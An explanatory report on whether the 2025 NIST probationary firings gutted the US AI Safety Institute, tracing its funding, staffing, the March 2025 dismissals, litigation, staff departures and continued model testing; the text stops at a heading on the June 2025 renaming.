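# Did the 2025 NIST layoffs gut the US AI Safety Institute?

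## What the AI Safety Institute was, and why it was easy to cut

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small federal office that tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and wrote voluntary guidance for the companies that build them. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the US Commerce Department. In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to the White House, NIST was preparing to fire up to about 500 recently hired employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025). Fortune (2025) wrote that the firings "may prove fatal" to the institute.

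The institute still exists under another name, which makes it harder to say whether the layoffs gutted it. People might reasonably call an office gutted if it lost its staff, if it kept most of its staff but could no longer do its job, or if it kept doing the job while the government took away its mandate and independence. The evidence on each is different.

### A new office in an old laboratory

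NIST was founded in 1901 and was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. Its main work is measurement. Its scientists set national standards for weights and measures and created one for DNA profiling, and five of them have won Nobel prizes for work they did there. It had 3,400 employees at the end of 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). It gives companies standards but has no power to enforce them. Laurie Locascio, then about to leave as director, described the agency's relationship with companies as "pretty seamless."

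NIST already had experience with AI. Its researchers were working on information retrieval and speech recognition in the 1990s, and later spent years measuring bias in facial recognition. The agency had also written the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. That made NIST an obvious place for the Commerce Department to put the work President Joe Biden assigned it in an October 2023 executive order on AI. The department announced the institute in November 2023. The institute's first assignment was to turn the framework into concrete evaluations and technical guidance, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

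In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly director of the institute and Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, its chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Kelly came from the White House, where she was one of the main people behind the executive order, and left the institute in February 2025. Raimondo later added Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

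CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) reproduces a July 2024 interview in which Kelly described the institute's work. The staff would test new models before release, write guidance for developers, and do research to improve both. The institute had just released its first major guidance in draft, with seven objectives and 21 practices to prevent deliberate misuse of powerful models, such as for cyberattacks or the development of chemical and biological weapons. It also had a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other groups to supply expertise and comments.

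AISI had very little money for this work. The spending package that Biden signed in March 2024 provided up to $10 million, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*; other announcements left out the "up to". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* says NIST planned to spend the money on specialists in red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), a joint research center and the consortium. IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal* noted that the British government had started its own institute with £100 million, more than ten times as much. Biden asked for an extra $47.7 million for 2025, to be shared between AISI and other AI research and standards work. The 2026 appropriation was still up to $10 million,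 according to the think tank IFP.

The size of the staff is less certain. The usual figure of 20 to 30 people comes from CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which drew on public statements and private conversations with officials. But that range described the "more established" safety institutes around the world as a group. The American institute was one of them, so the range is only a fair guess at its size.

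If the institute had thirty employees, which is a guess, they would have been under 1% of NIST's workforce, and equal to 6% of the 500 dismissals in the news reports. You can infer almost nothing about AISI from the reported total, because NIST could have fired 500 people without dismissing anyone at the institute, and firing everyone there would have barely changed the total.

### Testing by permission

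The institute could examine an unreleased model only if the company that made it agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic formally agreed on August 29, 2024, when each signed a memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for access to major new models before and after their public release. They also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The agreements were voluntary, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that they were not legally binding.

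From what Kelly and NIST said at the time, a pre-deployment test was supposed to work roughly like this. The company gave the institute's staff access to an unreleased model. The staff ran it through evaluation suites, sets of tasks that show whether a model could help someone do a particular kind of harm. The main worries were cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST is a measurement agency and doesn't know much about bioweapons, so the institute drew on experts from the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and on the defense and intelligence agencies for cyber. Finally, in collaboration with the UK institute, the staff told the company what they had found and suggested improvements, and the company decided what to do next.

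Five people can't do much of this work, which takes more labor than it sounds. How well a model does on a task depends heavily on the tools and instructions it is given, so testers have to try many arrangements before they can say what it is capable of. Someone then has to read the output. In a 2026 analysis of what the institute's successor would need, IFP described evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, got there by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

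It is hard to establish how many such tests the institute finished before 2025. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute* says the institute ran pre-deployment evaluations under both memoranda, but the page is machine-generated and so a weak source. The best-known evaluations were joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, done with the UK institute in late 2024.

The institute could not block the release of a model if a test turned up something alarming, or demand a model from a company that refused to share it. Kelly said, "We're not a regulatory organization." *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the lack of regulatory powers as a feature the institute shared with its British and Japanese counterparts. Biden's order did place one real obligation on companies. Those training models above a certain amount of computing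 power had to report them to the government, along with the results of their safety tests. But a different part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was responsible for this requirement, and it had not finished writing the rules by July 2024.

Staff cuts could do more damage to AISI than to a regulator, which keeps its legal powers even if it loses half its inspectors. AISI had no such powers. Companies gave it access because they had promised to, because it could draw on government knowledge they lacked, and because its staff were good enough to be worth talking to. If it lost enough of those people, companies would have little left to cooperate with.

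### Three years on probation

New federal employees serve a probationary period, during which the government can dismiss them with very little process. The Department of Commerce's *Probationary and Trial Periods* (2017) gives the department's usual period as one year for the competitive service, which covers most ordinary civil service jobs, and two years for the excepted service, which has its own hiring rules.

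Since 1987, NIST has run its own, stricter personnel system, in which scientists and engineers can spend up to three years on probation because a year is often too short to tell whether someone's research is good. Two court rulings later weakened this arrangement, and NIST strengthened it again with a set of legal waivers, which NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012) lists.

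The institute began operating in early 2024, so a scientist who joined in the first week on the full three-year probationary term would have stayed on probation until early 2027. Even on a one-year term, most of the staff would still have been on probation in February 2025 or would have only just finished it. Axios reported that month that most people at AISI were probationary because the institute was new. The likely exceptions were those who had transferred from elsewhere in NIST. Many of the agency's CHIPS staff, who run the semiconductor subsidies and research that Congress funded in 2022, were also on probation.

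Most federal employees get notice before a dismissal and can appeal it to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board. Probationary employees generally get neither, as the Congressional Research Service's *OPM v. AFGE and Related Litigation* (2025) explains. They can appeal only on narrow grounds, such as dismissal for partisan political reasons or marital status, or a failure to follow the proper procedure. NIST's scientists and engineers seem to have been even worse off, because the rules that NIST waived in 2012 include the one that grants those narrow appeals.

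Under the department's rules, a manager who dismisses a probationary employee for poor work or conduct must still say in writing what was wrong and when the job ends. That procedure assumes someone has reviewed that person's work and found it inadequate, so it is poorly suited to dismissing hundreds of people in a week.

On January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office, Charles Ezell, the acting head of the federal personnel office, issued *Guidance on Probationary Periods, Administrative Leave and Details* (Ezell, 2025), which described probation as a tool to "manage staffing levels" as well as to assess performance. Ezell gave agencies four days to list their probationary staff and told them to decide promptly whom to keep. The list covered people with less than one year in the competitive service or less than two in the excepted service. A NIST scientist in the second year of a competitive-service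 job would have been left off, but this did little to help AISI because it was barely a year old.

Even a government with no hostility to AI safety would have had AISI among its first candidates for cuts if it wanted to shed staff quickly and didn't much care which staff.

### The bills that failed, and the order that Trump revoked

AISI's other weakness was that no statute had created it. Congress had funded the institute for a year with the $10 million, but had not passed a law requiring it to exist or setting out its duties.

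Some members of Congress tried to pass a law authorizing the institute. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024, with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and the Democrat John Hickenlooper among the co-sponsors. In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte wanted to write the institute into law as the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The industry supported them. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter in October 2024 asking Congress to authorize AISI before the end of the year, and an earlier industry letter had argued that the institute would also help smaller firms, which can't afford serious testing of their own.

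Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and its chairman from 2025, stopped the Senate bill. According to Axios, the complaint was that the bill gave the Biden administration a way to over-regulate AI. Cruz's spokesman later said that the institute rested on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'"

The institute could not regulate anything, so the charge of over-regulation is weak if taken literally. A stronger version is that voluntary standards tend to become rules once other agencies adopt them. CSIS, which was friendly to the institute, had written in its summit debrief that AISI's guidance "could directly support federal rulemaking in every agency," so someone who opposed such rules had a reason to oppose the institute. Young offered to change the name or the text to meet objections, but the bill died with that Congress. As of July 2026, the body's duties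 were still not in law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

If the bill had passed, it would have made the office hard to abolish. It probably would not have protected the people who worked there, who would still have been on probation.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, the same day as Ezell's memo. This cancelled the tasks the order had given the Commerce Department, but it did not close the institute, which the department had set up within NIST to carry them out. The institute kept its employees, its appropriation and its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, and closing it would have taken a separate decision.

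AISI also had the backing of a second presidential document, a 2024 national security memorandum in which Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing of models before and after release. On that basis, the institute launched a taskforce with other agencies to test models for national security risks, which NIST (2024) announced that November. On his first day in office, Trump left the memorandum in force but ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, due by March 6. The institute could continue its work under the memorandum until then, but the Commerce Department could shrink or rename it without a new law.

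## The February 2025 reports and the dispute over them

Elizabeth Kelly left the institute on February 5, 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. She announced her departure on LinkedIn, and a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal reported no reason for it. Kelly wrote that she was "confident that AISI's future is bright." Her exit is weak evidence of a purge. Whitford (2025), in *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*, pointed out her strong ties to the Biden administration, and people that close to one president often leave when the next one arrives. But her exit left the institute without a permanent head to argue for its staff. NIST, its parent agency, had no permanent head either, because Locascio had already stepped down as director and Trump had not named a successor.

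The administration then kept the institute's staff away from the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 10 and 11, a meeting of around 100 countries. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), Vice President JD Vance led a delegation that included Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan from the White House science office. The White House cancelled the trips of officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security, including the institute's staff. Axios later wrote that AISI employees "had notably not been invited." The Reuters account is more exact and makes the episode look less like a snub aimed at one office, though the United States still attended without its own model testers.

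In Paris, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, a line that The Washington Times (2025) and many others quoted. He said it would be won by building, and gave power plants and chip factories as examples. The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open Forward Looking AI Agenda* (2025) also quotes him as saying this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window." The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration. Days later, Britain renamed its own AI safety body the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and disinformation from its work.

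Meanwhile the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk, was pushing agencies to fire their probationary staff. On February 13 the Energy Department fired hundreds of people at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The next day officials tried to reverse the firings but could not reach the people they had fired. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) described this in a February 18 letter urging Howard Lutnick, the newly confirmed Commerce Secretary, to protect his department's staff. They used weather forecasters as their main example and did not mention the AI Safety Institute.

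### The reports of February 19

The next day, Axios and Bloomberg reported that layoffs were coming to NIST too. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* cited sources who put the number at 497 people, or about one in seven of the agency's employees. These included 74 postdocs (researchers on short appointments after a doctorate), 57% of the CHIPS staff who worked on incentives, and 67% of those who worked on research and development. Bloomberg Government gave nearly the same proportions and reported that the incentives staff handled $39 billion in manufacturing incentives and the research and development staff handled $11 billion in research programs.

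Axios wrote that the cuts meant AISI "is gutted," but Bloomberg Government reported that AISI staff "could also face cuts" and that officials had not yet settled the scope of the firings. It also reported that some employees had received verbal notices that day. Neither outlet reported how many AISI employees were affected.

The word "gutted" seems to have been an inference. Axios's sources expected NIST to fire everyone on probation, and most of the institute's staff were on probation. The inference holds if NIST fired everyone on probation, but Bloomberg's sources said officials had not decided whether to do that. In a follow-up article, Axios wrote about what would happen if the cuts "go through."

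Later reports described the number less precisely. The Hill wrote that the layoffs could affect up to 500 staffers "in the AISI or Chips for America," when the list covered new employees across all of NIST. In April, WUOT (2025), a public radio station, carried an NPR report that about 500 people "have been terminated," although Axios had counted 73 dismissals in early March. People who relied on these reports could easily have concluded that the government had fired hundreds of AI safety testers, when it probably had only a few dozen.

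### What the critics thought the country would lose

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, objected the same day. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that firing probationary staff has an unusual effect in a new field, though he did not argue against the practice in general. The government had only just started serious work on AI safety, he said, so most of NIST's experts on catastrophic risk had only recently left the private sector, and firing the newest staff would remove nearly all of them.

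Green-Lowe also argued that the savings would be trivial, which the institute's tiny budget supports. In the statement, he asked senior officials to make exceptions at NIST. He appealed especially to Musk, who had just bid $97 billion for OpenAI and promised to make it a "safety-focused force for good" again.

Jim Secreto, Raimondo's former deputy chief of staff at the Commerce Department, told Axios that cuts to the CHIPS or AI safety staff "would be a mistake" even if Trump and Lutnick wanted a different policy. Secreto argued that they would do better to keep their technical, nonpartisan staff and hire more, because someone would have to carry out the new policy too. This objection is harder to answer than most of the others because it applies however much the administration changes policy.

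Frazier (2025), a law fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, described in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* how hard it had been for the government to hire AI specialists. Frazier noted that the Biden administration had reported hiring 250 AI practitioners by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 experts in the year to September 2025. Private labs paid far more than the government. Lynne Parker, whom the White House had just sent to Paris, had herself warned of a talent shortage. Frazier argued that if the government fired its recent recruits all at once, the next candidates might not apply.

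Frazier overstated the scale, however, by treating the roughly 500 people as AI experts and comparing them with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. Many of those on the list ran semiconductor programs. But his worry about recruitment doesn't depend on that number, since even a much smaller round of firings could put off a specialist considering a government job.

Critics also feared that the government would lose track of what frontier models, the most capable ones of the day, could do. A former senior Commerce staffer, whom Axios did not name, conceded that being "allergic" to the word safety might do no harm in the short term, but warned that officials would later know less about the most powerful models and Lutnick would have less say over them. Green-Lowe wrote of losing the "eyes and ears" the country needed to spot nuclear and biological risks.

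Green-Lowe went too far in calling the institute "the only office protecting us against catastrophe," since it relied on other departments for much of its weapons expertise. But without the institute, those departments' experts would have had a harder time getting access to unreleased models, and rebuilding that access would have meant persuading the companies to grant it again.

Critics' most common argument was about China. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China" (Meyer 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). Senator Hickenlooper said that weakening NIST would "cede ground to China." Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on February 25 that the layoffs would "directly jeopardize" the US ability to compete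 (Fortnam 2025, *House China panel's top Democrat raises concerns over NIST layoffs*).

Krishnamoorthi was writing about the CHIPS staff, and his argument is much stronger for them than for AISI because they were handing out money for factories. The institute affected competition with China indirectly, through standards. If American testers work out how to measure a model's abilities, other countries may adopt their methods, and American companies will not have to adapt to someone else's. Matt Schruers, who heads a tech industry group, said in the NPR report on WUOT that "we want the global AI benchmark to be written in English, not Mandarin." That is plausible, but nobody in this dispute offered evidence of how large the advantage would be. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a more modest claim, telling Meyer that closing the institute "would do nothing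 to make U.S. AI companies more competitive."

The critics could also quote Lutnick, who at his January confirmation hearing called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and said he wanted the world to follow American AI standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy had supported his nomination partly for that reason, according to Axios' *Commerce pick Lutnick gets tech nonprofit backing* (2025). Two weeks later they were objecting to cuts in his department. But Lutnick had not promised to avoid staff cuts, and he had told senators at the same hearing that he would review the department's chips programs and AI initiatives.

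### The case for the cuts

The administration said little in defense of the cuts. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to questions for The Hill's *Potential cuts at AI Safety Institute stoke concerns in tech industry*, and NIST did not respond to Bloomberg. On February 25, senators questioned Michael Kratsios, Trump's nominee for director of the White House science office, about layoffs and budget cuts at the science agencies. Kratsios said that, if involved, he would "bring to bear the importance of science and technological advice," according to AIP. The arguments for the cuts therefore have to come from the administration's allies and from Vance's remarks in Paris.

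It starts from the view that the main risk for the United States is falling behind. Vance had warned in a speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off." R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a break with earlier summits, where, in the think tank's view, the tone was "pessimistic and foreboding" and interest groups tried to slow or even pause AI. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech "a much-needed paradigm shift." Praise for the speech does not imply support for layoffs at NIST, though.

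Cruz's office applied this view to the institute when its spokesman, Christian McMullen, made the remark about an "alarmist notion." McMullen also told Axios that Cruz supported Trump's actions "to refocus America's critical AI mission." If McMullen was right about the institute, most of what the critics said about lost expertise matters little, because specialists in an exaggerated danger are not much of a loss and keeping them may lend official weight to the exaggeration. Biden had also set up the institute to pursue his own approach to AI, and a new president does not have to keep every office the last one started.

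Frazier anticipated that supporters of the layoffs might say removing risk-averse staff would speed up AI progress. He answered that NIST does the technical work for policies that others choose and does not set the country's AI strategy. That answer is good for NIST as a whole but weaker for AISI. Frazier came close to saying so when he found reduced capacity there "less of a surprise," because the institute's purpose was to mitigate risk and the administration had no intention of continuing Biden's safety agenda.

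The dispute over AISI therefore depends a lot on whether advanced models are dangerous enough to need government testing. People who think they might be will want testers regardless of the rest of the policy, while others will see AISI as a small office that the government can do without.

A simpler defense of the cuts had nothing to do with AI. Cruz said he was not worried and expected all government agencies to see cuts, according to FGS Global, a consultancy that summarized the reaction in Congress. Almost every office can explain why its own new hires are special, and the government could never shrink if it accepted all those explanations. But this argument is weaker against Green-Lowe because the White House had already allowed for exceptions. Its February 11 order on shrinking the workforce promised to exempt employees with national security duties, as House Science Committee Democrats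 reminded Lutnick. AISI tested models for national security risks, so it had at least a reasonable claim to an exemption.

### Singled out, or just new?

Axios wrote that the administration was "targeting" the institute, but that it was "yet to be seen" whether this was because of its work or because its staff were the easiest to fire.

The plan that the press described covered everyone at NIST on probation, including postdocs and the people subsidizing the chip factories that Vance had just praised. Other agencies were also firing new employees. On February 18 the National Science Foundation fired 168 people, about 10% of its workforce, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Committee Leaders Lofgren and Stevens Statement on NSF Employee Firings by DOGE* (2025). If officials had wanted to get rid of AISI because of its subject, they could have fired only its staff or closed it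 outright. It is very unlikely that anyone designed a government-wide purge of new employees to reach a few dozen model testers.

Musk is a possible complication, because he owned an AI company, xAI, while leading DOGE. But xAI had a testing agreement with the institute. Axios (2025) reported that the company signed it under Biden and never announced it, and that it became public on March 4, when the former Biden adviser Ben Buchanan mentioned it on a podcast. The agreement makes it a bit harder to argue that Musk was out to destroy AISI, though it doesn't show that he wanted to protect it.

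So the proposed firings look like the result of a general rule that happened to hit a new office very hard. The administration also disliked the safety agenda, but that threatened the institute's original purpose rather than its staffing. Axios wrote that observers took Vance's speech as a sign that AISI's focus would change "even with full staffing."

### The Republicans who objected quietly

Republicans in Congress were split, mostly in private. Sources told Axios that Republican senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran had pushed back against gutting NIST. In public, Young stressed the importance of NIST without directly criticizing the possible cuts, according to FGS Global. Young's and Rounds's offices declined to comment to Axios about the institute, as did those of Martin Heinrich and Chuck Schumer, the Democrats who had worked with them on AI policy. In the House, Obernolte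 had said earlier that month that he would reintroduce his bill to rename the institute. His office also declined to comment.

Young had a reason to be careful, because he still wanted to pass a law authorizing the institute, and a public fight with the White House over staffing would have made that harder. A spokesman told Axios that Young would wait to reintroduce his bill until the administration's plan was clear, and that he was open to changing AISI to fit it.

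By then the outlook for AISI had improved. Sources told Axios that NIST might spare its technical employees, which would include everyone at the institute. They also said that the staff were still working on national security questions with frontier models and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. On March 4, Axios reported that the institute had so far escaped the cuts, and attributed this to resistance in Congress, general support from the tech industry and the staff's technical expertise.

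## What was cut in March 2025, and what was lost in other ways

The day before that report, on Monday, March 3, NIST fired 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the CHIPS offices, and sources told Axios that none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same two figures, also from unnamed sources. Those 73 were about 15% of the 497 people in the February reports and about 2% of NIST's workforce.

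Court papers also make a much larger number unlikely. The Commerce Department identified 762 fired probationary employees across all its agencies. About 650 of them worked at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), according to a senator's spokesman quoted in FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements*. If that is right, only about 110 worked in the rest of the department, which includes NIST.

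The cuts hit the semiconductor programs hardest. A fired employee told GovExec that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff were gone, according to Nextgov. Reuters' sources counted 60 departures in a week from an office of 140, including the chief investment officer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025). The 60 probably include some people who quit. NIST kept part of the CHIPS staff because it was still paying companies. That same week, Trump vowed in a speech to Congress to dismantle the CHIPS Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025). If the administration was singling out any NIST program, CHIPS is therefore a more likely target than AISI.

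### Did AISI lose anyone?

The case that AISI lost nobody rests mainly on two statements from Axios's sources. Before the firings, they said everyone at the institute had technical expertise. Afterwards, they said NIST had fired no technical staff. If both statements are true, and "technical" means the same thing in each, AISI lost no one.

The numbers aren't enough to establish this without those statements. Subtracting the 42 CHIPS employees leaves 31 dismissals across the rest of NIST, which could have included an entire office of 20 to 30 people.

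The word "technical" leaves room for other cuts. NIST could have fired someone who handled the institute's agreements or budget without making either statement false. Someone can also have technical expertise and still hold an administrative or policy job. AISI had not hired only people who build and test models, since Kelly had come from the White House.

But Axios also reported directly that the cuts had spared the office. Two months later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described it as "narrowly dodging major DOGE cuts." That wording is consistent with a dismissal or two, but not with the mass firing of testers that people had expected in February.

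### Why the institute escaped

Axios (2025) gave its three reasons (Congress, industry and technical expertise) without attributing them to anyone, and no official publicly explained the decision in these reports.

The staff's technical expertise is the best supported of the three, because it fits the pattern of job losses across NIST. It does not seem to have been a rule for the whole Commerce Department, though. NOAA had fired about 650 people days earlier, and critics warned that this could disrupt storm alerts and hurricane tracking.

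The evidence of resistance in Congress is weaker. Axios's sources named three Republican senators who had defended NIST as a whole, but didn't say what the senators had done or whom they had persuaded.

Industry supported NIST, but its public letters came too late to explain the outcome. The Telecommunications Industry Association and other trade groups wrote to Lutnick on March 6, three days after the firings. A second letter followed on March 10 from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet and others, including two of the advocacy groups that had objected in February. Companies may well have lobbied privately before March 3, since they had asked Congress in 2024 to make the institute permanent.

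There may have been another reason, which Axios didn't mention. A federal judge in California had just ruled that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, had no authority to order other agencies to fire people. The ruling covered agencies other than NIST, and it didn't stop NIST's firings. "NIST apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it," the same fired employee complained to GovExec. But the ruling may have made it easier for officials to fire 73 people rather than 497, since they could no longer claim they had no choice. This is a guess, and the people who made the decision haven't confirmed it.

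### A few weeks back on the payroll

The fired employees soon got their jobs back, at least on paper. Maryland and other states sued on March 6, and a week later Judge James Bredar ordered 18 agencies and departments to reinstate their fired probationary workers. The government had said it was firing people for poor performance, but Bredar concluded that the firings were "reductions in force," or formal layoffs, and that the government had skipped the required procedure, which includes warning the states. The order covered NIST, according to AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025).

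Commerce complied with the court order without putting the terminated employees back to work. On March 17 its acting general counsel told them that the department was reinstating them and placing them on paid leave, according to Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025).

This lasted less than a month. On April 8 the Supreme Court threw out a similar order in the California case, and on April 9 a federal appeals court suspended the Maryland one. Both courts objected that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and neither decided whether the firings were lawful, according to Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025). On April 10 Commerce told the employees that it was reinstating their dismissals, effective from the original date. In September the appeals court ordered the lower court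 to dismiss the Maryland case, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Lose Bid to Stop Trump Firing Probationary Workers* (2025).

Four days after that defeat, William Alsup, the judge in the California case, ordered Commerce to change the date of the firings to April 9 or later. A few people had finished their probation between the old date and the new one, which made them ordinary employees, whom the government could not dismiss so easily.

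Commerce found 47 such people, three of them at NIST, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Agency's Opposition to Appellant's Amended Motion for Class Certification* (2026). NIST offered all three their jobs back in December 2025. Two chose to resign with back pay, and one returned to work on December 29. Across the department, 37 of the 47 agreed to come back.

That reversed very little of the March firings. The others who were fired may still win something, because in April 2026 a Merit Systems Protection Board judge let fired Commerce employees challenge their dismissals as a group, according to Federal Worker Rights' *Department of Commerce probationary employee class action*. But the litigation changed little for AISI, which had probably lost nobody to the firings.

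### The people who left anyway

NIST lost far more people in other ways. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, found in government personnel data that more than 700 people left the agency during 2025 and that it shrank by 17%. The data showed no formal reductions in force at NIST. About 80 of those who left had taken the administration's deferred resignation offer, which let employees resign and stay on salary until the end of September, or until December if they were eligible to retire.

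So NIST lost more people in 2025 than it would have under the February plan. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the 700 would have retired or changed jobs in any year, and the plan would have removed nearly 500 of the newest employees at once. But in a normal year NIST could have replaced people as they left. The administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, and new employees that year made up no more than 2% of the workforce at any of the science agencies Zhang examined.

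These figures cover all of NIST, so they can't show how many people AISI lost. If it had thirty employees and shrank at the same rate as the agency, it would have lost about five over the year. The actual loss could easily have been higher or lower. Most of its staff were too new to be tempted by early retirement, but AI companies wanted their skills, and they had just spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs.

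The documented losses at the institute were senior leaders. Besides Kelly, it lost Elham Tabassi, its first chief technology officer. On January 30, Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank, announced that Tabassi would run its AI and emerging technology program. Tabassi had more than 25 years in the civil service and had set up NIST's AI Innovation Lab in 2018. Nobody could replace that experience quickly, even without a hiring freeze. But the threat of layoffs at NIST probably had little to do with the departure, because Brookings announced it ten days after Trump took office and almost three weeks before the layoff reports.

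The best evidence of serious damage to expertise comes from another part of NIST. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Computer Security Division, which had 95 federal employees in February, had lost more than 20% of them to deferred resignations, buyouts and early retirement. Its chief, Matthew Scholl, left on April 30. Two of its group leaders, Tim Hall and David Ferraiolo, and roughly ten other people left in the same round. A former NIST official called the losses "massive," but a person familiar with the matter said the cryptography team had lost only one member and remained "very solid."

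None of these people worked for AISI. Their departure could still have hurt the institute indirectly, because AISI tested whether models could carry out cyberattacks and NIST's security specialists were obvious people to ask for help. This is an inference, though, and AISI could also get help from the defense and intelligence agencies.

Trump also proposed cutting $325 million from NIST's $1.2 billion budget for 2026, citing the agency's environmental grants, and employees were expecting a formal round of layoffs. Those layoffs did not show up in the 2025 personnel data, but people who expect to lose their jobs often start looking for new ones.

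### New instructions for the institute's partners

In early March, NIST also revised the cooperative research agreement under which outside researchers in AISI's consortium work with the institute. The new version removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members, and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness." Wired first reported the change that month, and EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* is a republished copy of its article.

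It also dropped work on labeling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from, which helps people spot deepfakes. One working group was assigned to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position."

Some later accounts made this sound more sweeping. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had told partner scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives, while Wired wrote only about the skills listed in an agreement. That agreement was for outside partners, so it doesn't show that AISI's own staff had stopped testing models for dangerous abilities. The specific tasks that Wired said NIST dropped concerned deepfakes and misinformation, not cyberattacks or weapons.

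Still, this is a documented loss, though of a different kind from the loss of staff. A researcher who had joined the consortium to work on fairness or deepfakes now had good reason to think NIST no longer wanted that work. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that by April the order to remove ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium later lost the word "Safety" from its name too.

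### The testing that continued

Meanwhile, AISI kept testing models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February, it said that AISI and the UK institute had tested the model before release. This is good evidence that AISI was still doing its main job in the first weeks of the Trump administration, around the time it lost its director. It is weaker evidence about what happened afterwards, because the testing came before the March firings and most of the year's departures. Anthropic's statement also doesn't show how thorough the testing was.

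The companies' agreements also survived, according to Axios's sources. That was encouraging, but staying in a voluntary agreement requires almost nothing of a company, which could still send the institute fewer models or send them too late for proper testing.

xAI's signed agreement does not prove that AISI tested its models. When the agreement became public in March, Axios could not establish whether Musk's company had ever offered its Grok models for testing. It was also unclear whether AISI had played any part in Grok 3, which xAI had released the month before. Neither xAI nor NIST responded to Axios.

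The agreement also exposed a conflict of interest. Musk's cost-cutting effort threatened an office that might test his company's models and that worked with two of xAI's main competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. He could have gained from protecting the institute if its tests helped xAI, or from weakening it if they turned up something embarrassing. Some industry watchers and former officials told Axios that the partnership was a good sign for AISI's survival. If they were right, that survival depended partly on the business interests of someone whose products the institute was supposed to examine. There is no evidence that Musk stepped in to save or cut AISI.

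## The renaming of June 2025 and the institute's later course

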